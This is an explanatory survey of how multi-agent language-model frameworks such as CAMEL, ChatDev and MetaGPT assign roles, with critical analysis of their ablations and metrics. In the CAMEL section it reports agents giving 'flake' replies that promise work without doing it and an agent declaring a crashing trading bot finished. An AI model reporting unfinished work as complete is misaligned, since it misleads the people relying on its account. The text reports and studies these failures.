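# Role specialisation in multi-agent LLM frameworks, from the fixed roles of CAMEL and MetaGPT to agents generated for each task

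## What a role is in a multi-agent language-model system

A multi-agent language-model system is a program in which several agents, each running on a language model, work together on one task. Each agent usually has a role, such as programmer, reviewer or researcher, an arrangement that roughly imitates how a company divides work among its staff. The best-known early systems date from 2023, and most of their designers wrote the roles in advance. Other designers have a language model read the task and then write or select the roles the task seems to need. Researchers disagree about how much either kind of role contributes, partly because the word "role" covers several things that a designer can change separately.

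### One model, two roles

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a short word or a piece of a word) at a time. It retains nothing between calls, so the text it receives has to include anything it should take into account. The context window is the maximum length of that text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that runs on the company's Claude models and has a limit of 200,000 tokens. The system cuts off text beyond that limit, so the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory early on.

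The input to a language model normally opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that define the model's role and rules. ChatGPT's default system prompt includes the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", according to *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023). An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with such instructions. An ordinary program sends the model its system prompt and the messages so far, carries out any action the output specifies, such as a web search or a test run, adds the result to the message history and calls the model again.

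Suppose a user asks for a small game of Gomoku, in which two players compete to place five stones in a row. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example. One system prompt assigns the model the role of a programmer, who must return complete Python files and leave no function empty. Another assigns it the role of a tester, who must run the game and report every error but must not rewrite the code.

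The surrounding program calls the model with the programmer's prompt and the user's request, and receives code. It then calls the same model with the tester's prompt and that code. If, for example, the game crashes because the code never imports a library it needs, the tester's output is a report of the crash. The surrounding program adds this report to the programmer's history and calls the programmer again. The loop stops when the game runs cleanly or after a set number of rounds.

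The model itself does not change between the two calls. Qian and colleagues write their pairs of agents as I = ρ(LLM, P_I) and A = ρ(LLM, P_A), where I gives instructions, A carries them out, and P_I and P_A are their system prompts. The operation ρ, which they call role customization, consists of assigning the system prompt. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, call a team homogeneous when its agents share one model and have much the same abilities, so that most of the difference between them comes from their prompts. They call a team heterogeneous when its agents run on different models, or have different functions, permitted actions or information.

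### Four things that the word bundles together

The tester in the Gomoku example has an identity, which the prompt gives it, and a responsibility, which covers what it must produce and what it must leave alone. It has access to a tool for running the game and to the resulting error messages. It also has a place in the order of work, after the programmer and before the next revision.

Published systems combine these in different proportions. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) specifies all four: a name and profile, a goal with constraints, tools and documents suited to the job, and a fixed position in a sequence. *MAC-AMP* (2026), a system for designing antimicrobial peptides (short protein chains that act against microbes), concentrates on identity and responsibility. Its profiles contain a title, an expertise, a goal and a charter of what the agent may decide. In the prompt explained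 in the documentation of CAMEL-AI, the organisation behind CAMEL, the sentence that assigns the role is next to "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!", which establishes who gives the orders. Another line, which has nothing to do with expertise, controls turn-taking by making the assistant end each answer by asking for the next request.

Access distinguishes some roles much better than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common roles with their typical tools. A coder has a code interpreter and a linter (a program that flags likely mistakes), and a tester has a test runner and tools that measure how much of the code the tests run. Planners, reviewers and critics have no tools in this list. If a reviewer runs on the same model as the coder and receives the same text, only its instructions distinguish it from the coder.

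It matters which of the four affects performance, because identity, the most visible one, appears to have little effect when researchers test it alone. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* compared system prompts with and without a persona on 2,410 factual questions across four families of models, and found that adding a persona brought no improvement. A persona did help on some questions, but automatic methods for choosing that persona in advance often did no better than chance.

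Later results are slightly more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) examined open-ended answers to 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles and found small differences overall. The personas made answers sound more expert and more structured, but less readable and less direct. They did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that expert personas can help on some kinds of task and hurt on others, such as knowledge retrieval.

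All of these experiments test a model that answers by itself, so they do not settle what a persona does inside a team. Given these results, though, if a team of agents with job titles outperforms a single model, the titles are probably not the main reason. The agents' responsibilities, tools, separate histories and order of work are the first explanations to examine.

### What a designer can fix and what a model can generate

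Besides the content of each role, a team has a structure. Someone or something must decide the names of the roles, the number of agents, the order in which they work, and which agents may message which others. Qi and colleagues describe who may message whom as a set of links among the agents. Five agents that can all message one another have 5 × 4 = 20 one-way links, while five agents in a chain have four. The links alone do not determine the order of work. In MetaGPT, every agent can read from a shared pool of documents, but the agents work one after another because each waits for the documents it depends on.

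A system can be fixed in one of these respects and open in another. CAMEL always pairs two agents that take turns, but the names of their roles change with the task. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Solo Performance Prompting (SPP), which lets the model choose the names and number of its personas but keeps the procedure they follow the same. Static and adaptive roles are therefore best seen as the ends of a scale, and a system may be at different points on it for names, numbers, order and communication.

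When the roles are chosen also matters. The designer can choose them before any task exists, as in ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose simulated software companies have the same roles whatever the user asks for. The user can choose them when submitting the task. *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, gives the example of a person who wants a trading bot and names a Python programmer and a stock trader. For the paper's large datasets, a model generated the roles instead. A model can choose roles at the start, after reading the task, or keep choosing them during the work, when intermediate results show that something is missing. For example, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system reviews its subagents' results and may then create more subagents.

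Qi and colleagues divide role allocation more simply, into static and dynamic. They credit static roles with clear boundaries and low coordination overhead, but fault them for rigidity when a task changes. Dynamic roles adapt, but it takes extra effort for the agents to keep reassessing the task and one another. The survey seems mistaken in describing AutoAgents as choosing roles from a pool of available agents. In *AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a planner writes each agent's profile, goal and constraints for the task at hand, and only the tools come from a predefined set.

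Adaptive systems also keep some fixed roles. AutoAgents has a permanent planner and three permanent observers, and Anthropic's system has a permanent lead agent and a permanent agent that adds citations. In both systems, a designer wrote the roles that create or check the other roles.

A model was already generating its own personas four months after CAMEL, and designers were still writing fixed profiles in 2026, so the main systems did not move steadily from fixed roles to generated ones.

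| First published | System | How it settles the roles |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CAMEL | The user names two roles; the designer fixes how they converse |
| July 2023 | ChatDev | The designer fixes the staff of a software company and a chain of paired conversations |
| July 2023 | SPP | One model invents several personas after reading the task |
| August 2023 | MetaGPT | The designer fixes five jobs and the documents that pass between them |
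| 2023 | AgentVerse | A model recruits a team and can change it after each round |
| September 2023 | AutoAgents | A planner drafts a team and a plan for each task |
| 2023 | DyLAN | The system rates candidate agents and drops the least useful ones |
| 2024 | AFlow | A search program looks for a good workflow before the system goes into use |
| 2025 | Puppeteer | A trained orchestrator picks the next agent at every step |
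| 2025 | OWL | A trained planner hands subtasks to replaceable specialists |
| June 2025 | Anthropic's research system | A lead agent creates subagents during the task |
| February 2026 | MAC-AMP | The designer fixes professional profiles that stay the same across tasks |

AFlow fits none of the four moments neatly, since a program makes the choice, but makes it before the user's task arrives.

### Why researchers expected specialisation to help

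The simplest argument for roles is the division of labour. Hong and colleagues point out that human organisations break complex work into smaller jobs and set standards for the work passed between them, so that a colleague can check each result before an error spreads. Qi and colleagues add a reason specific to language models. As a task grows, it becomes hard to fit the required skills into one agent because the instructions, the demands on the context window and the objectives start to conflict. For example, a single prompt might ask an agent to write quick, inventive code and also to be relentlessly suspicious of that code.

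A second argument comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many simple processes. The CAMEL paper opens with a line from that book, in which Minsky attributes intelligence to the great variety of the mind's parts rather than to any "single, perfect principle". CAMEL's first author, Li, describes Minsky's agents in the talk *Building AI Society with Agents* as mindless processes that can do only simple things until they join in societies.

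The analogy is loose because Minsky's agents were simple and unlike one another, whereas the agents in a homogeneous team are copies of one very capable general model. Any differences between the copies must come from their prompts, their tools and the information each has received.

The case for short, focused contexts is stronger. ChatDev passes only the finished solution of each phase to the next, without the conversation, partly because the models of 2023 could not hold the whole history and partly to keep each agent on its own subtask. Anthropic's subagents each search in their own context window and send back condensed findings. This benefit does not depend on job titles, since two agents with identical instructions and separate histories would also have it.

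Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, had long wondered why anyone would run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt to a strong model usually works, but Anthropic's account changed his mind. The question still applies to any experiment in this field, because a team of agents costs more than a single agent and its results have to justify the extra cost.

### How experiments measure a role's contribution

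Researchers mostly rely on ablation, in which they remove one component, run the system again and measure how far the results fall. When Qian and colleagues removed the roles from all of ChatDev's system prompts, software quality fell further than after any other removal they tried. But the deleted text also included working instructions, such as a preference for graphical interfaces and a demand for careful bug-hunting. The ablation therefore removed both identity and part of the responsibility, so the drop in quality cannot be attributed to either one alone.

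For programming tasks the usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves with its first attempt. Two common test sets are HumanEval, with 164 handwritten problems, and MBPP, from which Hong and colleagues used 427 Python tasks. Automated tests decide whether a solution counts. The general measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a system writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass the tests, then

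pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k programs, drawn at random from the n, all fail. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is already 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53, so scores for different values of k are not comparable.

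For a team of agents, "first attempt" means the first program the team submits. MetaGPT's engineer may test and repair its code up to three times before submitting it. Comparing MetaGPT with a model that writes its answer once and never runs it therefore measures the combined effect of the roles, the extra computation, and the feedback from running tests.

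## How CAMEL pairs two agents in assigned roles

When CAMEL appeared in March 2023, people normally used a chat model by typing a request, reading the answer and typing the next request. Li and colleagues wanted to take the person out of that loop, because guiding a model through a long task requires knowledge that the person may lack. Someone who has never traded shares, for example, will struggle to tell a model, step by step, how to build a trading program. In CAMEL, the person supplies only an idea and two role names, and one agent writes instructions for the other to carry out.

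### From an idea to a conversation

In the trading-bot example, the stock trader gives the instructions and the Python programmer carries them out. Li and colleagues call the instructing agent the "AI user" and the answering agent the "AI assistant". Both are language models, despite the word "user", and in the experiments both were gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model.

A third agent, the task specifier, first rewrites the idea, because the pair needs a concrete task and someone outside the field may struggle to write one. It receives the idea, both role names and a word limit, with an instruction to make the idea more specific and imaginative. In the example, it proposed a bot that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a particular stock and trades on the result. The person had never mentioned social media, so the specifier made the main design decision before the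 trader or the programmer wrote anything.

The conversation itself is a simple loop. According to CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.societies.role_playing*, it begins with a ready-made message that asks for instructions one by one, which the program sends to the AI user in the assistant's name. Let M(t) be the history up to round t, a list of pairs that each contain an instruction I and a solution S. If U is the model with the user's system prompt and A is the model with the assistant's, the next round is

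I(t+1) = U(M(t))

S(t+1) = A(M(t), I(t+1))

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {(I(t+1), S(t+1))}

The user agent writes an instruction based on the conversation history. The assistant agent writes a solution based on the history and that instruction, and both messages are added to the history. The two agents therefore work from the same information, except that the assistant also has the latest instruction. In the basic version neither has tools, so only their system prompts and their turns in the conversation distinguish the trader from the programmer.

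An optional planner splits the task into subtasks in advance, and an optional critic, either a person or another agent, chooses among several proposed messages at each turn. In CAMEL-AI's code, both are off by default and the task specifier is on.

In the trading-bot conversation, the trader first told the programmer to install the necessary Python libraries, and the programmer replied with a list of libraries and the commands to install them. The trader gave thirteen more instructions, requesting functions that score the mood of a tweet, fetch a share price and place an order, and finally a loop that runs these steps every minute. After that, it declared the task complete.

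The assistant's answers, if pasted into one file, would produce a program that crashes. The assistant had defined two functions with the same name, the first with three inputs and the second with seven. Python keeps only the later definition, but the final loop calls the function with three inputs. Neither agent could run the code, so neither saw an error message. A model instructed to act as a stock trader decided that the bot was finished.

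### The inception prompt and the failures behind it

The designers write text only before the conversation starts, and from then on each agent's output is the other's prompt. Li and colleagues call this inception prompting and quote the film *Inception*, which is about planting an idea in someone's mind. No person corrects the agents later, so the opening prompts have to prevent problems. The researchers describe four problems they saw in the agents' conversations.

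In role flipping, the assistant starts giving instructions and the user starts following them. In one example, the two had switched roles by the third message. The AI user asked for access to a Google Docs folder, and the assistant replied in the user's format, with an "Instruction" and an "Input", requesting the first document for review. The AI user then answered like a typical assistant, apologising that, as a language model, it could not see the documents.

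Sometimes the assistant repeats its instructions. When asked to design an exercise to help actors take direction, it announced an exercise and then repeated the request word for word. In a "flake" reply, the assistant promises work but does none. When asked for a script, it answered only that it would write one. The remaining failure is an endless exchange of thanks and goodbyes after the work is over. In the published example, one agent pointed out that the conversation seemed stuck in a loop, but the goodbyes resumed because neither agent could stop the program.

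Most lines of the inception prompt address one of these problems. The two system prompts largely mirror each other. In each, "I" refers to the agent's partner, so the rules read as if the partner had written them.

| Line, shortened | Whose prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| "Never forget" your own role and your partner's | Both | Assigns the roles |
| "Never flip roles!", followed by who instructs whom | Both | Against role flipping |
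| The task, then "Never forget our task!" | Both | Keeps the conversation on the subject |
| One instruction at a time, in a fixed format | User | Keeps the user in charge and makes the messages usable as training data |
| Instruct, and do not ask questions | User | Keeps the user in charge |
| Decline what is impossible, immoral or illegal, and explain why | Assistant | Against harmful or false answers |
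| Start with "Solution:" and be specific, with examples | Assistant | Against flake replies |
| End with "Next request." | Assistant | Keeps the conversation moving |
| Write a fixed end-of-task marker once the task is solved, and never before | User | Against endless thanks and goodbyes |

Li and colleagues identify no line in the prompt that specifically targets repeated instructions, though the demand for a specific solution comes closest. The prompt for programming tasks is stricter. It forbids the assistant from asking questions, which they had found could contribute to role flipping, and requires the simple present tense, which rules out "I will". A few months later, ChatDev deliberately used a brief role reversal to have the assistant ask for missing details before answering.

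An ablation suggests that the lines can work against each other. When the researchers removed the required opening and closing of the assistant's answers, considerably more conversations reached the end-of-task marker, and fewer stopped because the assistant had given an instruction. But flake replies increased significantly. The format seems to have reduced flake replies while making the assistant more likely to give instructions, possibly because "Next request." is itself a small demand on the user. Adding the planner had the same mixed effect.

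Better wording could not have solved every problem, because some instructions were impossible to carry out. An AI user might ask the assistant to book a meeting, although neither agent had a calendar. The assistant would ask for access, the user would reply that a language model has none, and the pair would lose track of the task. The Google Docs example has the same problem. In the previous section's terms, these agents had an identity and a responsibility but lacked the access that the responsibility required.

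### How a conversation ends and what it costs

The surrounding program stops the conversation when any one of five conditions holds:

- The user has given no instruction for three rounds.
- The assistant gives the user an instruction, which the program treats as a role reversal.
- The user writes the end-of-task marker.
- Either agent reaches the model's token limit.
- The conversation reaches 40 messages.

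Only the end-of-task marker indicates success, and it reflects the AI user's own judgement that the task is complete. If the agents reverse roles, the program ends the conversation without repairing the reversal.

Li and colleagues illustrate the four failures with examples but do not report how often each occurred; systematic counts of failures in multi-agent systems came later. They did chart why their conversations ended. In AI Society, their dataset of conversations on general tasks, the most common reason was that the assistant had given an instruction, so the prompt often failed to prevent role flipping. In the programming conversations, it was the token limit, since answers with code are long. Few conversations of either kind lasted for 40 messages. CAMEL-AI's documentation still lists role flipping among the challenges that the framework helps agents overcome, which seems too strong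 given how often it ended these conversations.

The 40-message limit is there to control costs. The model has to read the whole history again before it writes each message. If a conversation has n messages of L tokens each, the amount of re-reading is

L × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = L × n(n − 1) / 2.

At 150 tokens a message, the agents write only 6,000 tokens over 40 messages, but the model processes 150 × 780 = 117,000 tokens of earlier messages. With 20 messages the figure is 150 × 190 = 28,500, so doubling the conversation's length roughly quadruples the total. These figures exclude the system prompts, which the model also processes at every call. The researchers warned that without a limit, a pair that kept exchanging thanks could make thousands of calls and run up a bill of hundreds of dollars.

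### Role flipping in later models

Stronger models still had this problem. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. They looked for "echoing", in which an agent abandons its role and takes on its partner's, such as a customer agent that starts offering room packages as a hotel would. Depending on the model, this happened in 5% to 70% of the conversations that ended in a deal. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to detect echoing, and it agreed with human annotators in 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations.

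These rates do not apply directly to CAMEL, because the negotiating agents had private information and partly conflicting interests, while CAMEL's pair shares a goal and a history. Echoing was much rarer in a medical consultation, where no money was at stake. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority may have helped the agents stay in their roles, and CAMEL's division between an agent that instructs and one that answers might help similarly.

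One remedy they tried resembles CAMEL's instruction "Never flip roles!". They told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Such instructions helped modestly, but Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash still echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across all versions of the prompt. The drift began at turn 7.6 on average, so a short test could easily miss it. Repeating the role every few turns disrupted the conversations.

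A fixed reply format with one field for the agent's role and another for its message worked best, reducing echoing to about 9%. Part of that drop may come from the choice of models, since the test left out the Gemini models, some of which had very high rates. CAMEL's "Solution:" label is a weaker device of the same sort because it identifies only the kind of message, while the later format makes the agent name its role every time.

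### Generated names in a fixed protocol

To build the AI Society dataset, Li and colleagues prompted a model to list 50 roles that an assistant could play and 50 common occupations or groups of internet users. The first list runs from accountant to zoologist, and the second includes gamers, truck drivers and YouTubers. The model then generated ten tasks for each pairing of entries from the two lists, which gives 50 × 50 × 10 = 25,000 conversations.

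CAMEL, the first of these systems, already used language models to generate role names. However, it generated the roles first and then invented tasks to suit them, whereas later adaptive systems start with a task and work out which roles it needs. All 25,000 conversations also used the same formats and stopping rules, whether the assistant was a chef or a lawyer.

*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which collects multi-agent methods in one codebase, classifies CAMEL as having fixed roles and a fixed pattern of communication. This is misleading unless "role" means a place in the conversation rather than a job title. *MASLab* gives the same classification to the role-playing version of OWL, a later system from CAMEL's developers that adds tools.

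The researchers also sketched a three-role version of the trading-bot task, in which the trader first works out a plan with a technical lead, who then instructs the programmer. Each stage is still a conversation between two agents, and only the plan passes from one stage to the next.

A major purpose of the conversations was to serve as training data, which explains the rigid format of the user's messages. According to Li's talk, the Code dataset covers 50,000 combinations of 20 programming languages, 50 subject areas and 50 tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, produced the mathematics and science data without a paired agent. It wrote and solved 50,000 problems in mathematics and 20,000 each in physics, chemistry and biology. The paper includes a warning that the data may contain false information. One of its printed physics samples wrongly describes a constant-pressure process as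 isochoric, which means constant volume.

The data had some value as training material. After the researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on all of it, the model's HumanEval scores rose from 10.5% to 14.0% on pass@1 and from 36.5% to 57.9% on pass@100. For comparison, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 69.4% on pass@1. Li also lists two outside models, MPT-30B-Chat and Nous-Hermes-13b, whose developers used CAMEL data. This evidence doesn't show whether two agents solve a task better than one, because the trained models answer alone.

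### Whether the pair beats a single answer

To compare CAMEL's conversations with single attempts by one model, Li and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from AI Society and 100 from Code. GPT-4 turned each CAMEL conversation into one final solution, and gpt-3.5-turbo answered the same task in a single attempt. People compared the two answers to the AI Society tasks side by side, without knowing which was which, and cast 453 votes. They did not assess the code, which is hard to do without running it. GPT-4 judged the answers to both sets of tasks.

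| Tasks and judge | CAMEL preferred | Single answer preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society, human votes | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society, GPT-4 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Code, GPT-4 | 76% | 24% | 0% |

The margins are large, and the human and machine judgements broadly agree, but the comparison favours CAMEL in several ways unrelated to roles.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that GPT-4, a stronger model than the two agents, rewrote their solution but not the single answer. Its instructions were to extract a full and detailed solution from the agents' conversation and present it as its own. Li and colleagues had sensible reasons for this step, since the conversations were too long for gpt-3.5-turbo and their format would have revealed their origin. However, they could have had GPT-4 rewrite the single answers too. Where GPT-4 was also the judge, it was partly assessing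 its own writing.

The single model also had only one attempt, while the pair could exchange up to 40 messages, so the pair's answers naturally covered more. The judging prompt listed level of detail among its criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers. This can mislead, as in one of their samples, where the task was to build a tool that suggests the best cuts for complex film footage. CAMEL's answer contained what looked like working scripts for splitting a video into frames and tracking faces, but it left suggesting cuts to further development. The single model gave a general six-step plan. Neither answer delivered the tool, though CAMEL's is more impressive to read.

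In another test, the researchers made the single model somewhat stronger by telling it to think step by step. GPT-4 still preferred CAMEL's answer in 68% of cases and the single model's in 28%. The paper lacks a control in which a single agent keeps extending and revising its answer until it has used as many tokens as the pair, and GPT-4 then rewrites the result in the same way.

No ablation isolates the effect of the roles either. The closest one kept the role names, "Never flip roles!" and the end-of-task marker, but removed the lines on who instructs whom and how to answer. GPT-4 preferred the results of the full prompt in 75% of cases and those of the shortened prompt in 25%. This is evidence that the rules of cooperation improve the results. The researchers did not test the same rules with agents called simply "user" and "assistant", so we can't tell whether names such as "stock trader"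 and "Python programmer" contributed anything.

Later work gives another reason to treat such percentages with caution. On a set of mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that one method ranked first under one scoring procedure and tenth under another. Scoring procedures for mathematics can be checked against correct answers, but most AI Society tasks have none, so they can be judged only by preference. Huang and colleagues' main comparison of general methods does not include CAMEL, so it cannot supply the missing control. The 2023 results do support the narrower claim that a long exchange of instructions and solutions, written up by GPT-4, usually beat a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo.

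## How ChatDev divides software work into paired conversations

In CAMEL's trading-bot conversation, one pair of agents handled everything from choosing libraries to writing the finished program, and neither could run the code. ChatDev, which appeared four months later, also uses pairs of agents, but it gives each pair a small part of the work and runs the program before delivering it. *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023) presented ChatDev as a simulated software company that follows the traditional waterfall model, in which each phase finishes before the next begins. The first version had four phases. The version in the 2024 conference paper, also by Qian and colleagues, has three: design, coding and testing.

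### The chat chain

The three phases contain five subtasks, and each subtask is a conversation in which an instructor gives instructions and an assistant answers with solutions. Qian and colleagues call this sequence a chat chain, and they fixed both the sequence and the roles in advance. The main roles are a chief executive officer (CEO), a chief technology officer (CTO), a programmer, a reviewer and a tester.

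| Phase | Subtask | Pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design | CEO and CTO | Decisions such as the programming language |
| Coding | Code writing | CTO and programmer | A first version of the code |
| Coding | Code completion | CTO and programmer | Code for functions that the programmer left empty |
| Testing | Code review | Reviewer and programmer | Corrections based on reading the code |
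| Testing | System test | Tester and programmer | Corrections based on running the code |

Within a conversation, the agents work much as CAMEL's do. Inception prompting sets up their roles, and each message draws on the conversation so far. For the Gomoku game, the agents first settled on a desktop application in Python. The programmer then wrote the board, the rules and the window, but left some functions empty. In one comment, the reviewer pointed out that the functions for detecting a winner and a full board were unfinished and explained how to write them. The test run crashed because the code used an undefined name, and the programmer corrected the file.

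A subtask ends when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation. An ordinary program can check both conditions, whereas CAMEL relied on the AI user to judge whether the task was complete. However, the code can also stop changing because neither agent can find a remaining bug.

The design conversation has no code to compare, so the agents end it by stating their decision in a fixed format. In the first version, they sometimes agreed without using the format. The program then started a new conversation, gave the assistant the full record and prompted it to summarise the decision.

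### What passes from one pair to the next

Each pair receives only the solutions of earlier subtasks, so the model has much less text to process. Suppose each of the five conversations lasts ten rounds, or 20 messages of L tokens each. The formula for re-reading in CAMEL gives 190L tokens per conversation, or 950L for all five. One conversation of 100 messages would require re-reading 4,950L tokens, about five times as much. The actual reduction is smaller because the model also has to read the solutions, and code is long. The length of code is also why the first version of ChatDev kept only the latest version of the code in the history.

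The Gomoku example also shows that this approach can lose details. The CTO suggested Python with Pygame, a library for making games, but the pair recorded only "Python" as its decision. The next instruction was for the programmer to choose a suitable library for the interface, and the programmer chose Tkinter. The project's final list of required libraries included both.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in *E2EDev*, a benchmark for systems that build whole programs. Sharing too much context dilutes the key information, while sharing too little, which is the risk ChatDev's designers chose, weakens the influence of early design choices on the code.

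### Asking for details before answering

Qian and colleagues use the term "code hallucination" for empty functions, missing libraries and undiscovered bugs. A vague instruction such as "fix the error" makes these more likely, because the programmer has to guess what is wrong. In their remedy, communicative dehallucination, the assistant asks for the exact detail before giving its solution.

Suppose the Gomoku program announces the winner in a message box, but the code never imports the part of Tkinter that provides message boxes. The exchange would go as follows:

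1. The tester, as instructor, reports the crash and tells the programmer to add what is missing.
2. The programmer leaves the code alone for now and asks which library the code needs, and which part of it.
3. The tester replies that the code needs the `messagebox` module from Tkinter.
4. The programmer adds the import and returns the revised file.
5. The pair moves on to the next problem.

A normal exchange goes from the instructor (I) to the assistant (A) and back, or I → A → I. Dehallucination extends this to I → A → I → A → I, with the assistant briefly directing the conversation in the middle.

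CAMEL ends the conversation when the assistant gives an instruction, and ChatDev's prompts also guard against unplanned role flipping. ChatDev's planned reversal is safer because it has a narrow purpose and a clear end. The assistant asks for a detail, the instructor supplies it, and the assistant goes back to work. ChatDev uses this reversal only during code completion, review and testing, where the ten-round limit also applies.

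In the test conversations, 45.76% of the errors were "ModuleNotFound", and "NameError" and "ImportError" accounted for 15.25% each. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that the model tends to omit import statements. But a missing import statement normally causes a NameError, while Python reports ModuleNotFound when it can't find a module that the code tries to import. The most frequent error was therefore an import of a module that was absent or misnamed, and an exact name is useful in that case too.

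The instructor and the assistant run on the same model and share the conversation, so the instructor seldom knows anything that the assistant doesn't. The benefit of pairing them probably comes from separating the diagnosis from the repair. The first version of ChatDev had a similar mechanism called "thought instruction", which Qian and colleagues based on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a single model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A single agent that had to name the missing import before changing the code might benefit just as much, but the ablation did not test this.

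### The dataset and the quality score

For their experiments, Qian and colleagues built the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD). It contains 1,200 short descriptions of programs for education, work, everyday life, games and creative tasks. A language model generated the descriptions and the researchers curated them. In the 2024 paper, the agents ran on ChatGPT-3.5. On average, they took about 148 seconds, used about 23,000 tokens and wrote 144 lines of code per program.

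The researchers score the programs on three measures:

- Completeness is the share of programs that contain no placeholder code, such as a function with only a note to finish it later.
- Executability is the share of programs that compile and run.
- Consistency is the similarity between the description and the code. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, r for the description and c for the code, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, r · c / (|r| |c|). The researchers remove comments from the code first, because comments may repeat the description.

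Quality is the product of the three. For the full system this gives

0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 = 0.3953.

This does not mean that 39.53% of the programs were good. If 56% of programs are complete and 88% run, the share that are both complete and runnable could be anywhere from 44% to 56%, and the formula cannot show where in that range it lies. The score is mainly useful for comparing versions of the system:

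| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after code writing | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
| Stops after code completion | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Stops after review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
| Full system | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| Without dehallucination | 0.4700 | 0.8400 | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
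| Without role descriptions | 0.5400 | 0.5800 | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |

In the last two rows, the three averages multiply to 0.3152 and 0.2313. The published scores are slightly lower, but the order of the versions is the same.

Code completion improved quality far more than any other step in the chain. Review added only 0.0027 to quality, because more programs ran afterwards but fewer were complete. Testing also left more programs able to run and fewer complete, but the loss of completeness was smaller. The programmer seems to have left new placeholders while fixing other problems, and no later step is devoted to filling them.

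### What the researchers removed with the roles

When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions, nearly all of the loss was in executability, which fell from 0.88 to 0.58, while completeness hardly changed. They conclude that assigning roles is important, but the descriptions also contained instructions on how to do the work. Without "prefer GUI design", the programmer wrote programs that run only on the command line, and without "careful reviewer for bug detection", the reviewer's comments became too general to lead to many changes.

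These two observations only partly explain the lower executability. Command-line programs are normally easier to get running than graphical ones. Less careful reviewing would leave more bugs, but with the role descriptions in place, 77% of programs already ran after code writing, before any review or test. Without the descriptions, only 58% ran at the end of the chain. The published averages do not show whether the first version of the code was already worse or the later conversations broke programs that had worked.

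Whether a sentence counts as part of a role or as an instruction also depends on where the designer puts it. In the first version's Gomoku example, the requirement for a graphical interface was in the message that asked the programmer for code, while the programmer's role text listed programming languages and experience. Deleting the role texts would have left that requirement in place, whereas the same kind of deletion removed it in the later system.

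ChatDev's ablation compares a version of the system that has job titles and working instructions with a version that has neither. A better test would also include a version with only titles and a version with only instructions.

### What the scores miss

ChatDev counts a program as complete if its code contains no placeholders. A missing feature leaves no placeholder, so a program can be complete by this definition and still lack most of what the user wanted. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their agents often implement only simple logic. When asked for an information management system, for example, the agents might write fixed records into the code instead of having the program read a database.

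In the Gomoku example, the programmer's repaired function for detecting a winner has no placeholder either. As printed, the function never checks for five stones in a row, and it calls another function that the file doesn't define, so the program would crash when the game first used it. The researchers may have shortened the code for publication. If the program contained the function as printed, a test that only opened the window would not reveal these faults.

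Consistency is an even weaker guide to whether a program works. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, ran ChatDev's scoring script on seven other agent systems, all using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Average consistency stayed between 0.71 and 0.85. As one system, SE-Agent, revised its programs over three iterations, their consistency rose from 0.71 to 0.79, while the share that ran fell from 90% to 26%. Code can resemble the description in vocabulary and subject even when it doesn't run.

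Ambiguity in the descriptions makes stricter testing difficult. Liu and colleagues cite a dictionary tool that should "manage words", which could mean editing entries or bookmarking them. Their own benchmark has 46 web projects with 244 detailed requirements and 703 automated tests that imitate a user's actions. Using GPT-4o, a later model, ChatDev fully met 42.71% of the requirements.

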